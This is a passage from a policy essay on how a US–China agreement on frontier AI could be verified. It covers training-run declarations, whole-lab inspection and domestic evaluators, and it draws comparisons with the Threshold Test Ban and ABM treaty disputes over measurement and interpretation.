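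A developer might also start a smaller run and later decide to continue past 10^26 FLOP. It would then have to stop and wait 30 days, wasting 36 million chip-hours, or $72 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. To avoid that, developers would probably declare every run that might grow past the threshold. Each government could then receive a long list of declarations and struggle to tell which mattered.

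The larger difficulty is that the leading country may not want such an agreement. According to the War on the Rocks article, advance warning appeals to both sides if they expect development to continue and doubt that a small lead will last. The burden of emergency efforts to catch up must also outweigh the value of secrecy. If a large lead gave one country a lasting advantage, that country would have little reason to warn its rival. Trump seems to hold something close to this second view, as he told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins". A government that believes this will probably reject advance warning, however well the verification works.

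### When proof of compliance gives away too much

The War on the Rocks author draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is therefore possible only if:

access needed to prove compliance ≤ access the inspected state can safely give

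This simplifies their argument, since access isn't a single quantity, but it shows why good faith may not be enough. Two governments could both intend to comply and still be unable to agree if one needs more access to be convinced than the other can safely allow.

The problem is worst when a state can't check compliance from outside and permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise from a distance. A fermenter could be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of legitimate commercial secrets.

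Data centres fall somewhere between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve a chatbot, a drug company and an intelligence agency. An inspector who checks chip counts, connections, utilisation and network traffic could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing for a war, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers exchanging ways to test for dangerous capabilities one of the most valuable things US–China talks could produce. However, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also be used to train a model to carry them out. The governments could start by sharing descriptions of methods and lists of warning signs, and keep the test questions private.

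The proposed solution is "filterability", which means designing monitoring so that the compliance result can be separated from everything else. The inspected state should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise to ignore what they saw. The author considers this approach unproven for frontier computing against a hostile government.

Filtering could work for part of the task of advance warning. If the methods in the previous section mature, the secretariat could confirm that a declared run matched its declaration without revealing the data or the model's design. But the declaration itself can't be filtered, because its purpose is to inform China that an American laboratory is about to start a very large run. That information is commercially and militarily valuable.

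China could learn more from a series of declarations than from a single one. If a laboratory declares runs in January, April and July, China can expect another in October and draw conclusions if there isn't one. Declaring only quarterly totals would hide some of this pattern, but a 90-day run could then end before China heard about it.

Filtering would be hardest at a site that mixes commercial and secret work. Suppose the 50,000-chip site has 108 million chip-hours in 90 days. Its operator can openly account for 70 million, and an American intelligence agency uses the other 38 million. Inspectors would need some evidence about those 38 million chip-hours to rule out a hidden training run. Even if they never saw the agency's work, they would learn roughly how much computing it uses there.

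Better AI won't necessarily make verification easier. It may help inspectors recognise a forbidden run from less data, so they need less access. But it also helps them infer more from the data they receive, especially if they combine it with satellite images, job advertisements and publications, so less access is safe to give. Data that seems harmless today might also reveal much more to a future system. Deleting the raw data soon after each check would help if both sides could confirm the deletion.

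### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Choussat and Khoja (2026), researchers at the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, propose "whole-lab inspection" in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. American and Chinese inspectors would work on site at each other's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to almost everything, including internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could also question employees and examine hardware.

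The proposal needs little new technology because AI companies already monitor themselves closely. According to Choussat and Khoja, most record employees' screens and keystrokes, and they constantly save logs of experiments. A company could give inspectors read access to these systems.

| | Incident channel | Advance warning | Whole-lab inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who discloses | Governments | Laboratories, cloud providers and cluster operators | AI companies |
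| What | Serious AI incidents, not yet defined | Planned runs above a threshold, then chip use | Messages, code, logs, hardware and chip use |
| When | After an incident, with no public deadline | Before the run, then during monitoring | Continuously |
| To whom | The other government | A joint secretariat | Inspectors from both countries |
| What inspectors may see | No inspections | Narrow reports, and a suspected site under managed access | Almost everything inside the company |

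This access would support limits that can't be enforced by counting FLOP. To prevent AI systems from rapidly improving their successors, inspectors could check whether the jobs that use the most computing involve research on new capabilities. They could also limit how long AI agents work on their own and prevent the agents from starting training runs. They could measure how much more capable post-training had made a model, and permit post-training only in some subjects, such as safety or narrow scientific work.

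Inspectors could still disagree about the same facts. Suppose an AI system designs 200 experiments in a day and an engineer approves each one after a ten-second look. The company could call this human-led research, while a Chinese inspector could call it autonomous research with only nominal human approval. Choussat and Khoja would also allow training on formally verified code (programs with a mathematical proof of correctness), but a model that gets better at writing such code may also get better at programming in general. The agreement would need definitions for both cases, perhaps with a minimum amount of human review for each experiment.

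The proposal does not try to separate the compliance result from other information. Choussat and Khoja argue that revealing this other information would do little harm because states can already steal much of it. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs in company chats, and a determined government can bribe insiders or break into networks. In their view, a country that raced ahead would soon lose its secrets to its rival anyway.

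Many individual secrets may be stolen anyway, but theft is slow and usually incomplete. An inspector with a login would get the whole record every day, and the country with the lead would give up more than it received. Choussat and Khoja could reply that stolen methods are worth less during a slowdown, when neither side may use them to build stronger models, but that holds only while the agreement lasts. If it collapsed after two years, both countries could use everything their inspectors had read to race each other.

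Inspectors' access could also make an attack easier. Choussat and Khoja suggest that if either country refused inspections or withdrew from them, the other could still slow that country down through export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. An inspector who had spent a year studying a company's network would know where such an attack would do the most damage. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar danger, which this fallback plan makes worse.

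Choussat and Khoja compare the inspectors they propose with the Americans and Russians who counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. Those inspectors could count warheads without learning how they worked, and the host could cover the warheads. But an inspector who has to decide whether an experiment is forbidden research must understand the experiment.

Software might restore some secrecy by searching everything inside the company and showing inspectors only suspicious material. Some automation would be necessary anyway. If 1,000 employees each write 50 messages a day and an inspector can read 2,000, the messages alone would occupy 25 inspectors. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors use the company's own AI agents or trusted outside ones. But China probably wouldn't trust an American company's model to search that company's files for violations, and the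 company wouldn't want a Chinese model to read them. A model that both sides had examined might work, but they would need to make sure nobody had tampered with it.

Whole-lab inspection also works only at laboratories that inspectors know about. To find hidden ones, Choussat and Khoja rely on chip makers' production and sales records, satellite images and electricity use, which have the gaps described in the previous section.

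The proposal's main strength is speed. If a disaster convinced both governments to stop, they could send people long before engineers finished a secure monitoring device. There is some demand for slowing down. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called for an international effort to pace automated AI development. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argued that controlling AI takes time, which the two governments could help create.

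There is less sign of it in government. Trump told Fox News after the Shenzhen summit that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations", but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He has also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support. Whole-lab inspection would therefore probably need the kind of political shock that Choussat and Khoja describe. That would make it more useful as an emergency plan than as a proposal for the next summit.

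### Evaluators and regulators at home

Companies and governments can start with inspectors from their own country. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment, according to ANI, an Indian news agency.

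China's regulators already have legal powers to inspect generative AI providers. The country's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give technical help. Officials must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential. The measures cover services offered to the public in China, so they would not apply to a model used only for internal research.

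The Chinese system is legally binding, while an American company could withdraw a voluntary promise. But an evaluator who works at a company every day might notice things an official would miss on an occasional visit. Neither arrangement gives information to the other country, and neither would settle a treaty dispute by itself.

If a treaty required "independent" evaluators, the United States and China could each claim to have them already. American officials might define an independent evaluator as one that belongs to neither the company nor the government, which would exclude a Chinese regulator. Chinese officials might reply that a private evaluator depends on the companies that invite it in, and that only a public authority can be independent of them. Both arguments would have merit. The rival government needs an evaluator that neither the company nor the company's home government can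 overrule or dismiss for an unwelcome finding. The treaty should therefore specify who appoints, pays and can remove the evaluators.

"Access" is just as ambiguous. It could mean sending questions to a finished model, watching a run in progress, or reading the code and the messages of the people who wrote it. Even the broad phrase "corporate communications" might leave out a company's correspondence with its lawyers, a Pentagon contract or a Chinese company's exchanges with the Communist Party. A list of the systems, locations and hours covered would be tedious to negotiate, but it would prevent many disputes over what the agreement allows.

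Domestic inspectors could still help prepare for an agreement by learning which records reveal a violation and setting up the company reporting that Triolo considers necessary for the incident channel. American evaluators and Chinese regulators could compare procedures on a made-up training run to find differences without exposing a real model.

### What China has accepted

Chinese officials have repeatedly supported dialogue. Guo called it an important pathway for global AI governance and said the United Nations should have a central role. Yuyuan Tantian also wants more countries to take part. Wang urged both countries to turn their leaders' understandings into policy. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggested that the talks next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. None of these statements offers foreign inspectors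 access to Chinese laboratories.

China also has a particular reason to distrust chip declarations. In November, the United States tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's Commerce Ministry called restrictions on remote computing an attempt to suppress the country's AI development, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. From Beijing's point of view, a register of every Chinese AI chip's location could be used to verify an agreement or to target the next round of export controls.

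The smuggled H100s that the MIRI drafters believe are in China would further complicate its first chip declaration. Declaring them would help American investigators trace the sellers, but omitting them would make the declaration false. The United States could offer an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date and promise not to use the register for export enforcement. That would weaken its export controls, but without such a promise it would probably receive an incomplete register.

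A joint paper from 24 November suggests that researchers from the two countries can at least discuss these problems in the same terms. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. They describe three approaches to checking these claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which they consider complementary. Whole-lab inspection would fit most naturally under oversight, and rechecking training runs under proof.

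The twelve co-authors, who include Lu Chuanying, Wang Dong and Jeffrey Ding, don't speak for either government. They note that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. They also discuss how to make research on verification trustworthy to both countries. Such research would be much easier to accept than foreign inspectors, because engineers could test a monitoring device on a small cluster that contained no secrets. If the American and Chinese teams interpreted the same result differently, they could fix the device or the agreement's wording before either government's secrets were at risk.

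## The Threshold Test Ban Treaty: a numerical limit that could not be measured exactly

In early 1963, American and Soviet negotiators were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion from far away but couldn't always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors. It asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three.

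The gap had once been much wider. Kennedy reminded Khrushchev that the United States had insisted on 12 to 20 inspections before reducing its request to eight to ten. A Western message in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* called the remaining difference "real and substantial", but not impossible to resolve. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and every extra inspection was also an opportunity for espionage. War on the Rocks points out that neither number came from a seismologist's calculation.

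On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The American and British negotiators replied that they still preferred a complete ban but could accept one limited to three environments, without inspections. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. To reach agreement, the governments left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors. Those tests could continue as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border.

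### A limit of 150 kilotons

In March 1974, the American and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in principle to ban underground nuclear tests above a certain size. Ifft, who was deputy to the chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the delegations wrote the treaty in five weeks in Moscow. His Soviet counterpart, Timerbaev (2007), writes in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that they left the limit blank for Nixon and Brezhnev to settle at their summit.

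The two leaders chose a limit of 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT and about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was a real constraint, since the Soviet Union conducted at least 24 tests above it between 1972 and 1976, and the United States at least 13.

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty on 3 July 1974, and its limit was to apply from 31 March 1976. Each country would check the other with its national technical means, mainly seismometers thousands of kilometres from the test site. To make these readings more accurate, a protocol required each country to describe the rock at its test sites and give the yield, or explosive energy, of two tests in each geologically distinct area. Those yields had to be as close as possible to the limit and at least 15 kilotons. However, the countries would exchange this information only when they ratified the treaty.

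The negotiators also had to deal with nuclear explosions for digging canals or putting out oil-well fires, which use much the same technology as weapons tests. To avoid arguments about intent, they classified explosions by location. Any explosion at a declared weapons test site counted as a weapons test, and a companion treaty of 1976 covered explosions anywhere else. That treaty treated several explosions as a group only if they followed one another within five seconds. The MIRI draft has no comparable rule for grouping training runs.

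### An allowance for mistakes

Bomb designers can't predict exactly how large an explosion will be. In spring 1974, Soviet negotiators suggested an understanding about "mistakes", and the two governments discussed it that autumn and again in 1976. FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* reproduces in full the resulting understanding, which provides that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year would not be considered a violation". Such breaches would still cause concern, and either government could request consultations. The United States added that it would review each one to check that it wasn't part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

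This allowance is not in the treaty or its protocol, both of which *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976) prints in full. The American government included the allowance in the documents it sent to the Senate on 29 July 1976. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a later report for Congress, describes it as a statement of understanding accompanying the treaty. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention would probably require an interpreter to take it into account as an agreement about the treaty's meaning. A strict reader could point out that the treaty itself bans "any" test above 150 kilotons.

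The understanding doesn't define "slight", so one government might apply it to 155 kilotons and another to 180. It also allows only one or two slight breaches a year. If a country designed five tests a year for exactly 150 kilotons, two or three would probably exceed that yield, so the country would have to aim lower.

The larger gap was that the understanding covered the testing country's mistakes in predicting a yield, but not mistakes in measuring it from abroad. If a Soviet device designed for 145 kilotons produced 155, the allowance could apply. But if it produced 145 and American seismologists estimated 200, the understanding offered no way to decide who was right. Most of the later dispute was about errors in measurement.

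### How seismologists estimated yield

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth. Seismologists measure the first ones to arrive, called P waves, and calculate a magnitude:

m_b = log(A/T) + B

Here A is the size of the recorded ground movement in nanometres, T is the length of one wave cycle in seconds, and B corrects for distance. After averaging the results from many stations, they convert the magnitude into a yield, Y, in kilotons:

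m_b = a + b log Y

The constants a and b come from explosions whose yields are known. The United States had published enough yields to establish the relationship for its Nevada test site (Evernden and Marsh, 1987), but the Soviet Union had announced only a few.

The Nevada constants didn't work for Soviet tests because the geology was different. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy in P waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is on old, cold rock that transmits them strongly. Unless seismologists corrected for this difference, they would greatly overestimate the yields of Soviet explosions, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment.

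Constants for both sites later became public. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give these relationships:

Nevada: m_b = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk: m_b = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Suppose a Soviet explosion has a magnitude of 6.0. The two sets of constants give:

Nevada: log Y = (6.0 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 ≈ 2.57, so Y ≈ 370 kilotons

Semipalatinsk: log Y = (6.0 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 2.07, so Y ≈ 117 kilotons

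The same signal could therefore come from a test at more than twice the limit or from one well below it. The table repeats the calculation for other magnitudes.

| Magnitude | Yield with Nevada constants | Yield with Semipalatinsk constants |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 119 kt | 34 kt |
| 5.8 | 209 kt, over | 63 kt |
| 6.0 | 370 kt, over | 117 kt |
| 6.2 | 653 kt, over | 215 kt, over |

Between magnitudes of about 5.68 and 6.08, the choice of constants alone determines whether the test appears legal.

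American officials knew about the geological difference and subtracted a "bias correction" from Soviet magnitudes, using classified constants. The dispute was over the size of the correction. Lynn Sykes, a Columbia University geophysicist who had been on the 1974 delegation, used 0.35 in calculations with colleagues. In the published Nevada formula, a correction of 0.35 turns a magnitude of 6.0 into 137 kilotons, while a correction of 0.25 turns it into 182, so a difference of only 0.1 could make a legal test look like a breach.

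### Two kinds of error

A wrong bias correction is a systematic error. It pushes every estimate in the same direction, so collecting more readings of the same kind doesn't remove it. Random errors can push an estimate either way, and seismologists can reduce them by combining independent methods.

Officials often described American estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. This meant that if the best estimate was 150 kilotons, the true yield would lie between 75 and 300 kilotons in 95 out of 100 cases. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that newer methods could reduce the factor to about 1.5, or a range of 100 to 225 kilotons. If the countries also calibrated the Soviet site with explosions of known yield, the factor could fall to 1.3, or a range of 115 to 195 kilotons.

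The Soviet Union could not use this range to test at 300 kilotons without risking detection, because the random error in any one test is unpredictable and repeated cheating is easier to recognise. Suppose the error factor is two, all errors are random and independent, and a country conducts ten tests at 225 kilotons. The chance that at least one estimate exceeds 300 kilotons is about 90 percent, compared with about 22 percent for ten tests at exactly 150 kilotons. Seismologists could therefore learn much more from a series of tests than from a single suspicious one.

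### The American accusations

The United States and the Soviet Union announced in 1976 that they would observe the 150-kiloton limit while the treaty awaited ratification. Accusations of Soviet cheating then began to appear in American newspapers, mostly through leaks to conservative columnists. Scientists couldn't disprove them because the same data could support an estimate above or below the limit. In March 1987, the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

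Part of the case against the Soviet Union was that several of its tests had produced much larger magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons. The largest explosions at the Kazakhstan site had also grown markedly about two years after the treaty was signed, which looked suspicious if the Soviet Union had already been testing up to the limit. But the Office of Technology Assessment found other possible explanations for the increase. The site had shown a similar pattern before the treaty, and the Soviet Union might have moved its larger tests there from another site.

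About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above 150 kilotons, though the number depends on the correction used. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. Measurement error would produce this result if both countries tested close to 150 kilotons. Sykes and his colleagues calculated that the six largest tests in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 averaged about 150 kilotons. Statistical studies by an American weapons laboratory also found the Soviet pattern consistent with compliance.

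That evidence doesn't prove that every test was legal. Ifft wrote two decades later that he still didn't know whether the Soviet Union had exceeded the limit, accidentally or on purpose, or how often the United States had accidentally done so. But the public evidence was too weak to justify accusing the Soviet Union of a general violation.

The accusation was also legally doubtful. Before ratification, international law obliged the two countries not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A series of one-megaton tests would probably have done that, but it is harder to argue that a single 160-kiloton test would have.

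Until the treaty was ratified, the Soviet Union didn't have to provide the data that would have improved measurements of its yields. This made the dispute harder to settle, because the Senate withheld its consent partly out of doubt that anyone could measure those yields well enough. Even the data might not have settled it, because the 1974 protocol gave the United States no independent way to check the yields the Soviet Union reported.

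### Measuring each other's explosions

The two governments began new talks on verification in November 1987. The United States wanted to use CORRTEX, a method its scientists had developed in the 1970s. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb's hole and lower a cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable and short-circuits it progressively higher up. Instruments at the surface record how fast this happens, which indicates the yield because larger explosions drive faster shock waves.

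The method needs careful surveying because, for a test near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance to the bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. It also brings foreign engineers and equipment to the test site. Its advantage is that it measures yield directly and doesn't depend on rock thousands of kilometres away.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country tried out its method on an explosion at the other's test site. Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both governments were satisfied with the results.

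In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a new protocol to replace the original one. It let each country measure the yield of the other's tests on site if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, and conduct on-site inspections if it was above 35 kilotons. The testing country had to announce every test in advance, and the other could use three seismic stations on the testing country's territory for specified tests. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. Soviet inspectors measured two more American explosions before American testing stopped in 1992. The Americans never used the new rules in the Soviet Union, which suspended its own tests in 1991.

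On-site measurement at every large test may not have been technically necessary. The Office of Technology Assessment had argued in May 1988 that CORRTEX and a well-calibrated seismic network would be about equally accurate, each to within a factor of 1.3. On-site measurements of a few explosions could have calibrated the network, which could then have measured later tests without foreign engineers present.

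The estimates had begun to change before the joint experiment. Scientific panels had repeatedly recommended a larger bias correction, and the American government had increased it several times. British seismologists, whose method gave lower estimates of Soviet yields, argued with their American colleagues for years before experts accepted that the British estimates were more accurate.

The politics changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, who was much more open to inspections than earlier Soviet leaders and whose campaign for a complete test ban put pressure on Reagan. Reagan offered to negotiate further limits on testing if the two governments first solved the verification problems. Better science had weakened the case against the Soviet Union, but ratification also required Gorbachev's willingness to admit American scientists. The limit had survived 14 years without ratification because neither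 government renounced it, despite the accusations.

### The same problem with FLOP

Utilisation could cause a similar dispute over a training run, even if both governments agreed on which operations to count. Suppose 10,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak of 990 trillion operations per second, run for one million seconds, or about 11.6 days. The run would use about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at 30 percent utilisation and 5 × 10^24 at 50 percent.

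A limit of 4 × 10^24 falls between the two estimates. If American analysts assumed that every Chinese cluster was as efficient as a good American one, they could consistently overestimate the size of Chinese runs, much as the Nevada constants exaggerated the yields of Soviet tests. The governments could reduce this error by running a job of known size on the actual cluster and jointly measuring its utilisation. They should do this before the limit takes effect, so that a dispute over ratification can't block the calibration.

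They could also agree on how to treat small excesses. If estimates were accurate to within a factor of 1.3, a run exactly at the limit of 4 × 10^24 FLOP could produce an estimate as high as 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP. An estimate between those two figures could lead to consultations and an examination of the operator's records, without counting as proof of a breach.

The developer should, however, get less leeway than a bomb designer, who learns the yield only after the explosion. A developer can keep an exact log of operations and stop before the limit, so an unintended excess is harder to excuse. If inspectors can confirm that the log is genuine and complete, they can replace the outside estimate with the real total.

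Other differences make training runs harder to check. A country can't stop a large underground explosion from sending seismic waves around the world, but a training run produces no comparable signal. The calibration also goes out of date sooner. The rock beneath Semipalatinsk barely changes, while better software could raise a cluster's utilisation from 30 to 50 percent. Inspectors would therefore need to repeat the test job after each major change to the chips or training software.

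## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty: old wording and new technology

The argument over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was mostly about how to measure an explosion. The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about whether the wording of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty applied to weapons that didn't exist when Nixon and Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

An ABM system shoots down incoming nuclear missiles. The two governments limited these systems because each expected the other to respond to an effective one by building more missiles. If neither could block a retaliatory strike, neither had much to gain from attacking first.

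The core commitment, in Article I of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, was that neither country would deploy ABM systems to defend its whole territory or provide a base for such a defence. Article III allowed one site around the capital and another around missile silos, each with at most 100 interceptors. A protocol later reduced this to one site per country. Each side would check the other with satellites and other national technical means, which could detect a launch site or a large radar but not an indoor experiment.

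Under Article V, neither country could "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile platforms on land. Both could still develop and test fixed land-based systems at agreed test ranges.

The negotiators knew that lasers might one day replace interceptor missiles, and they addressed this in Agreed Statement D, one of seven statements that the heads of the two delegations initialled on the day of signature. It covers future ABM systems "based on other physical principles" whose components could substitute for interceptors, launchers or radars. Specific limits on such systems would be "subject to discussion" and agreement. The statement, as printed in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), is meant to protect the ban on deployment and doesn't mention testing.

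### Testing a laser in orbit

In March 1983, Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed "Star Wars", which explored weapons that could destroy missiles from space. On 6 October 1985, his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, claimed on television that the treaty allowed countries to develop and test systems using new physical concepts, and barred them only from deploying them. Until then, the administration had told Congress and US allies that Article V applied to such systems too. That interpretation became known as the narrow reading, and McFarlane's as the broad reading.

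| Activity | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a fixed laser at an agreed range on land | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testing an ABM laser in space | Banned | Allowed |
| Testing an ordinary interceptor missile in space | Banned | Banned |
| Deploying an ABM laser anywhere | Banned unless both countries agree | Banned unless both countries agree |

The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, based the case for the broad reading on the definition in Article II. It describes an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Sofaer treated the list as complete. On his reading, a laser was therefore not an ABM component, and only Agreed Statement D applied to it, not Article V. He added that if the articles already covered lasers, Agreed Statement D would be unnecessary.

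Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, thought the word "currently" showed that the list was only an illustration. On his reading, an ABM system was anything that performed the function, so Article V banned every space-based version. Agreed Statement D still had a purpose, in his view, because the treaty allowed the testing of fixed land-based lasers and the parties needed a rule for what would happen if one worked. It would also have been odd to restrict 1972 technology so carefully but allow its successors to be tested in space.

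Both men also relied on the secret negotiating record. Sofaer pointed out that American negotiators had proposed an explicit ban on substitute "devices" and dropped it after Soviet resistance. Nunn said they had dropped it only in exchange for the text that became Agreed Statement D. He cited a Soviet negotiator, Viktor Karpov, who in 1971 had accepted that Article V would take account of the American wish to cover future systems. He also cited a memo that the American delegation's legal adviser, John Rhinelander, wrote two days before the signing, which included future technologies in the definition of an ABM system. The record was vague partly because the Americans didn't want to reveal their own laser research.

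Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in 1972, complained that the broad reading would gut the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*. But Paul Nitze, another member of the 1972 delegation and later Reagan's arms-control adviser, called the legal question ambiguous in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, written the day after McFarlane's broadcast. In a second memo, from March 1987, Nitze recalled that the United States had tried and failed to ban substitute devices, and that Agreed Statement D was a compromise.

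The parties' later conduct favoured the narrow reading. Every year from 1978 to 1985, the American arms-control agency sent Congress reports based on it. Neither country was known to have tested a space-based ABM weapon using the new technologies. In September 1972 a Soviet deputy foreign minister described the ban on creating mobile ABM systems without any exception for new technology, which counts against the argument by Sofaer's side that the Soviet Union endorsed the narrow reading only after McFarlane spoke.

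An interpreter applying Article 31 of the Vienna Convention would probably have chosen the narrow reading, because it fits the treaty's purpose and what both governments did for 13 years. The negotiating record is the weakest part of Nunn's case, since it includes evidence of Soviet reluctance. But Sofaer also had to explain why a ban on space-based systems contained such a large exception without anyone pointing it out to the Senate in 1972.

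### A reading that the administration didn't use

Five days after McFarlane's broadcast, Reagan signed a directive that avoided an immediate confrontation. The White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985) called the broad reading "fully justified" but kept SDI within the narrow reading. It described earlier American claims about future technology as unilateral assertions that reflected hopes more than Soviet agreement.

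By February 1987, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to use the broad reading. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* (1987), which are not a verbatim record, he complained that the narrow reading would force a planned space test, Delta 181, to aim for a near miss instead of a hit. Reagan asked why the administration should go to Congress at all and said "just do it". Frank Carlucci, by then the national security adviser, warned that Congress might respond by cutting SDI's funding. Secretary of State George Shultz also supported the broad reading, but wanted time to deal with the evidence against it. He acknowledged that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had presented the treaty to the Senate under the narrow reading in 1972.

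Even the broad reading might not have permitted the test Weinberger wanted. The test, Delta 181, would have used a rocket-propelled interceptor, which looked very much like the "interceptor missile" in Article II. Pentagon lawyers argued that its infrared and ultraviolet guidance was based on "other physical principles". Nitze noted that the United States already had an infrared-guided interceptor programme in 1972 and nobody had claimed it was exempt.

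Some officials proposed an even broader reading, in which one component based on new principles would exempt the whole system. Nitze tested this reading on the Soviet ABM system around Moscow. He thought common sense ruled out letting the Soviet Union replace only the interceptors' final guidance and then ignore the limits on the rest of the system. Sofaer, in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser of the Department of State*, cautioned that the broad reading would help only with certain tests, and that the treaty did not define a component based on other physical principles.

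The Soviet position was also ambiguous. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI research to laboratories for ten years, a stricter limit than the narrow reading. Afterwards Karpov said Moscow could accept the narrow American reading, according to the CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*. Roald Sagdeyev, director of the Soviet space research institute, said scientists considered manned space stations orbital laboratories. A limit to "laboratory" work might therefore have allowed some tests in space.

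The Senate had more influence on the outcome than the Soviet Union did. *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact* (Frye, 1986) describes how Nunn and other senators spent months getting the administration to hand over the negotiating record. In March 1987 Nunn published his criticism of Sofaer's work, and Sofaer conceded that his review of the Senate's 1972 proceedings had fallen short, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says*. Congress also used its budget powers to keep SDI tests within the narrow reading.

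The dispute then spread to the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987. If a president could reinterpret a treaty using documents the Senate had never read, senators had reason to demand every document before voting. The Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Threatens to Stall New Arms Pact* reported that Nunn threatened to delay ratification until the Senate received the full INF record. One senator complained in The New York Review of Books that both sides' appeals to the ABM record had "resolved nothing". When the Senate approved the INF Treaty in May 1988, it attached a condition that bound the United States to the interpretation the president and Senate shared at the time.

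Reagan never gave up the legal claim for the broad reading, but SDI stayed within the narrow reading in practice. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993, after eight years in which no test had depended on the broad one.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In 1983, American satellites detected a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space.

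That claim mattered because the treaty had different rules for similar equipment. The radar was a phased array, which steers its beam electronically and can follow many objects at once. Agreed Statement F limited such radars by their potential:

potential = average power in watts × antenna area in square metres ≤ 3 million

An antenna of 1,000 square metres would reach this limit with an average power of only 3 kilowatts. A large radar therefore usually needed one of the treaty's exceptions, which depended on the radar's purpose.

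| Purpose | Where a radar above the limit could stand | Krasnoyarsk |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking objects in space | Anywhere | Legal |
| Warning of a missile attack | On the country's edge, facing outward | Illegal |
| Guiding ABM interceptors | At a permitted ABM site or test range | Illegal |

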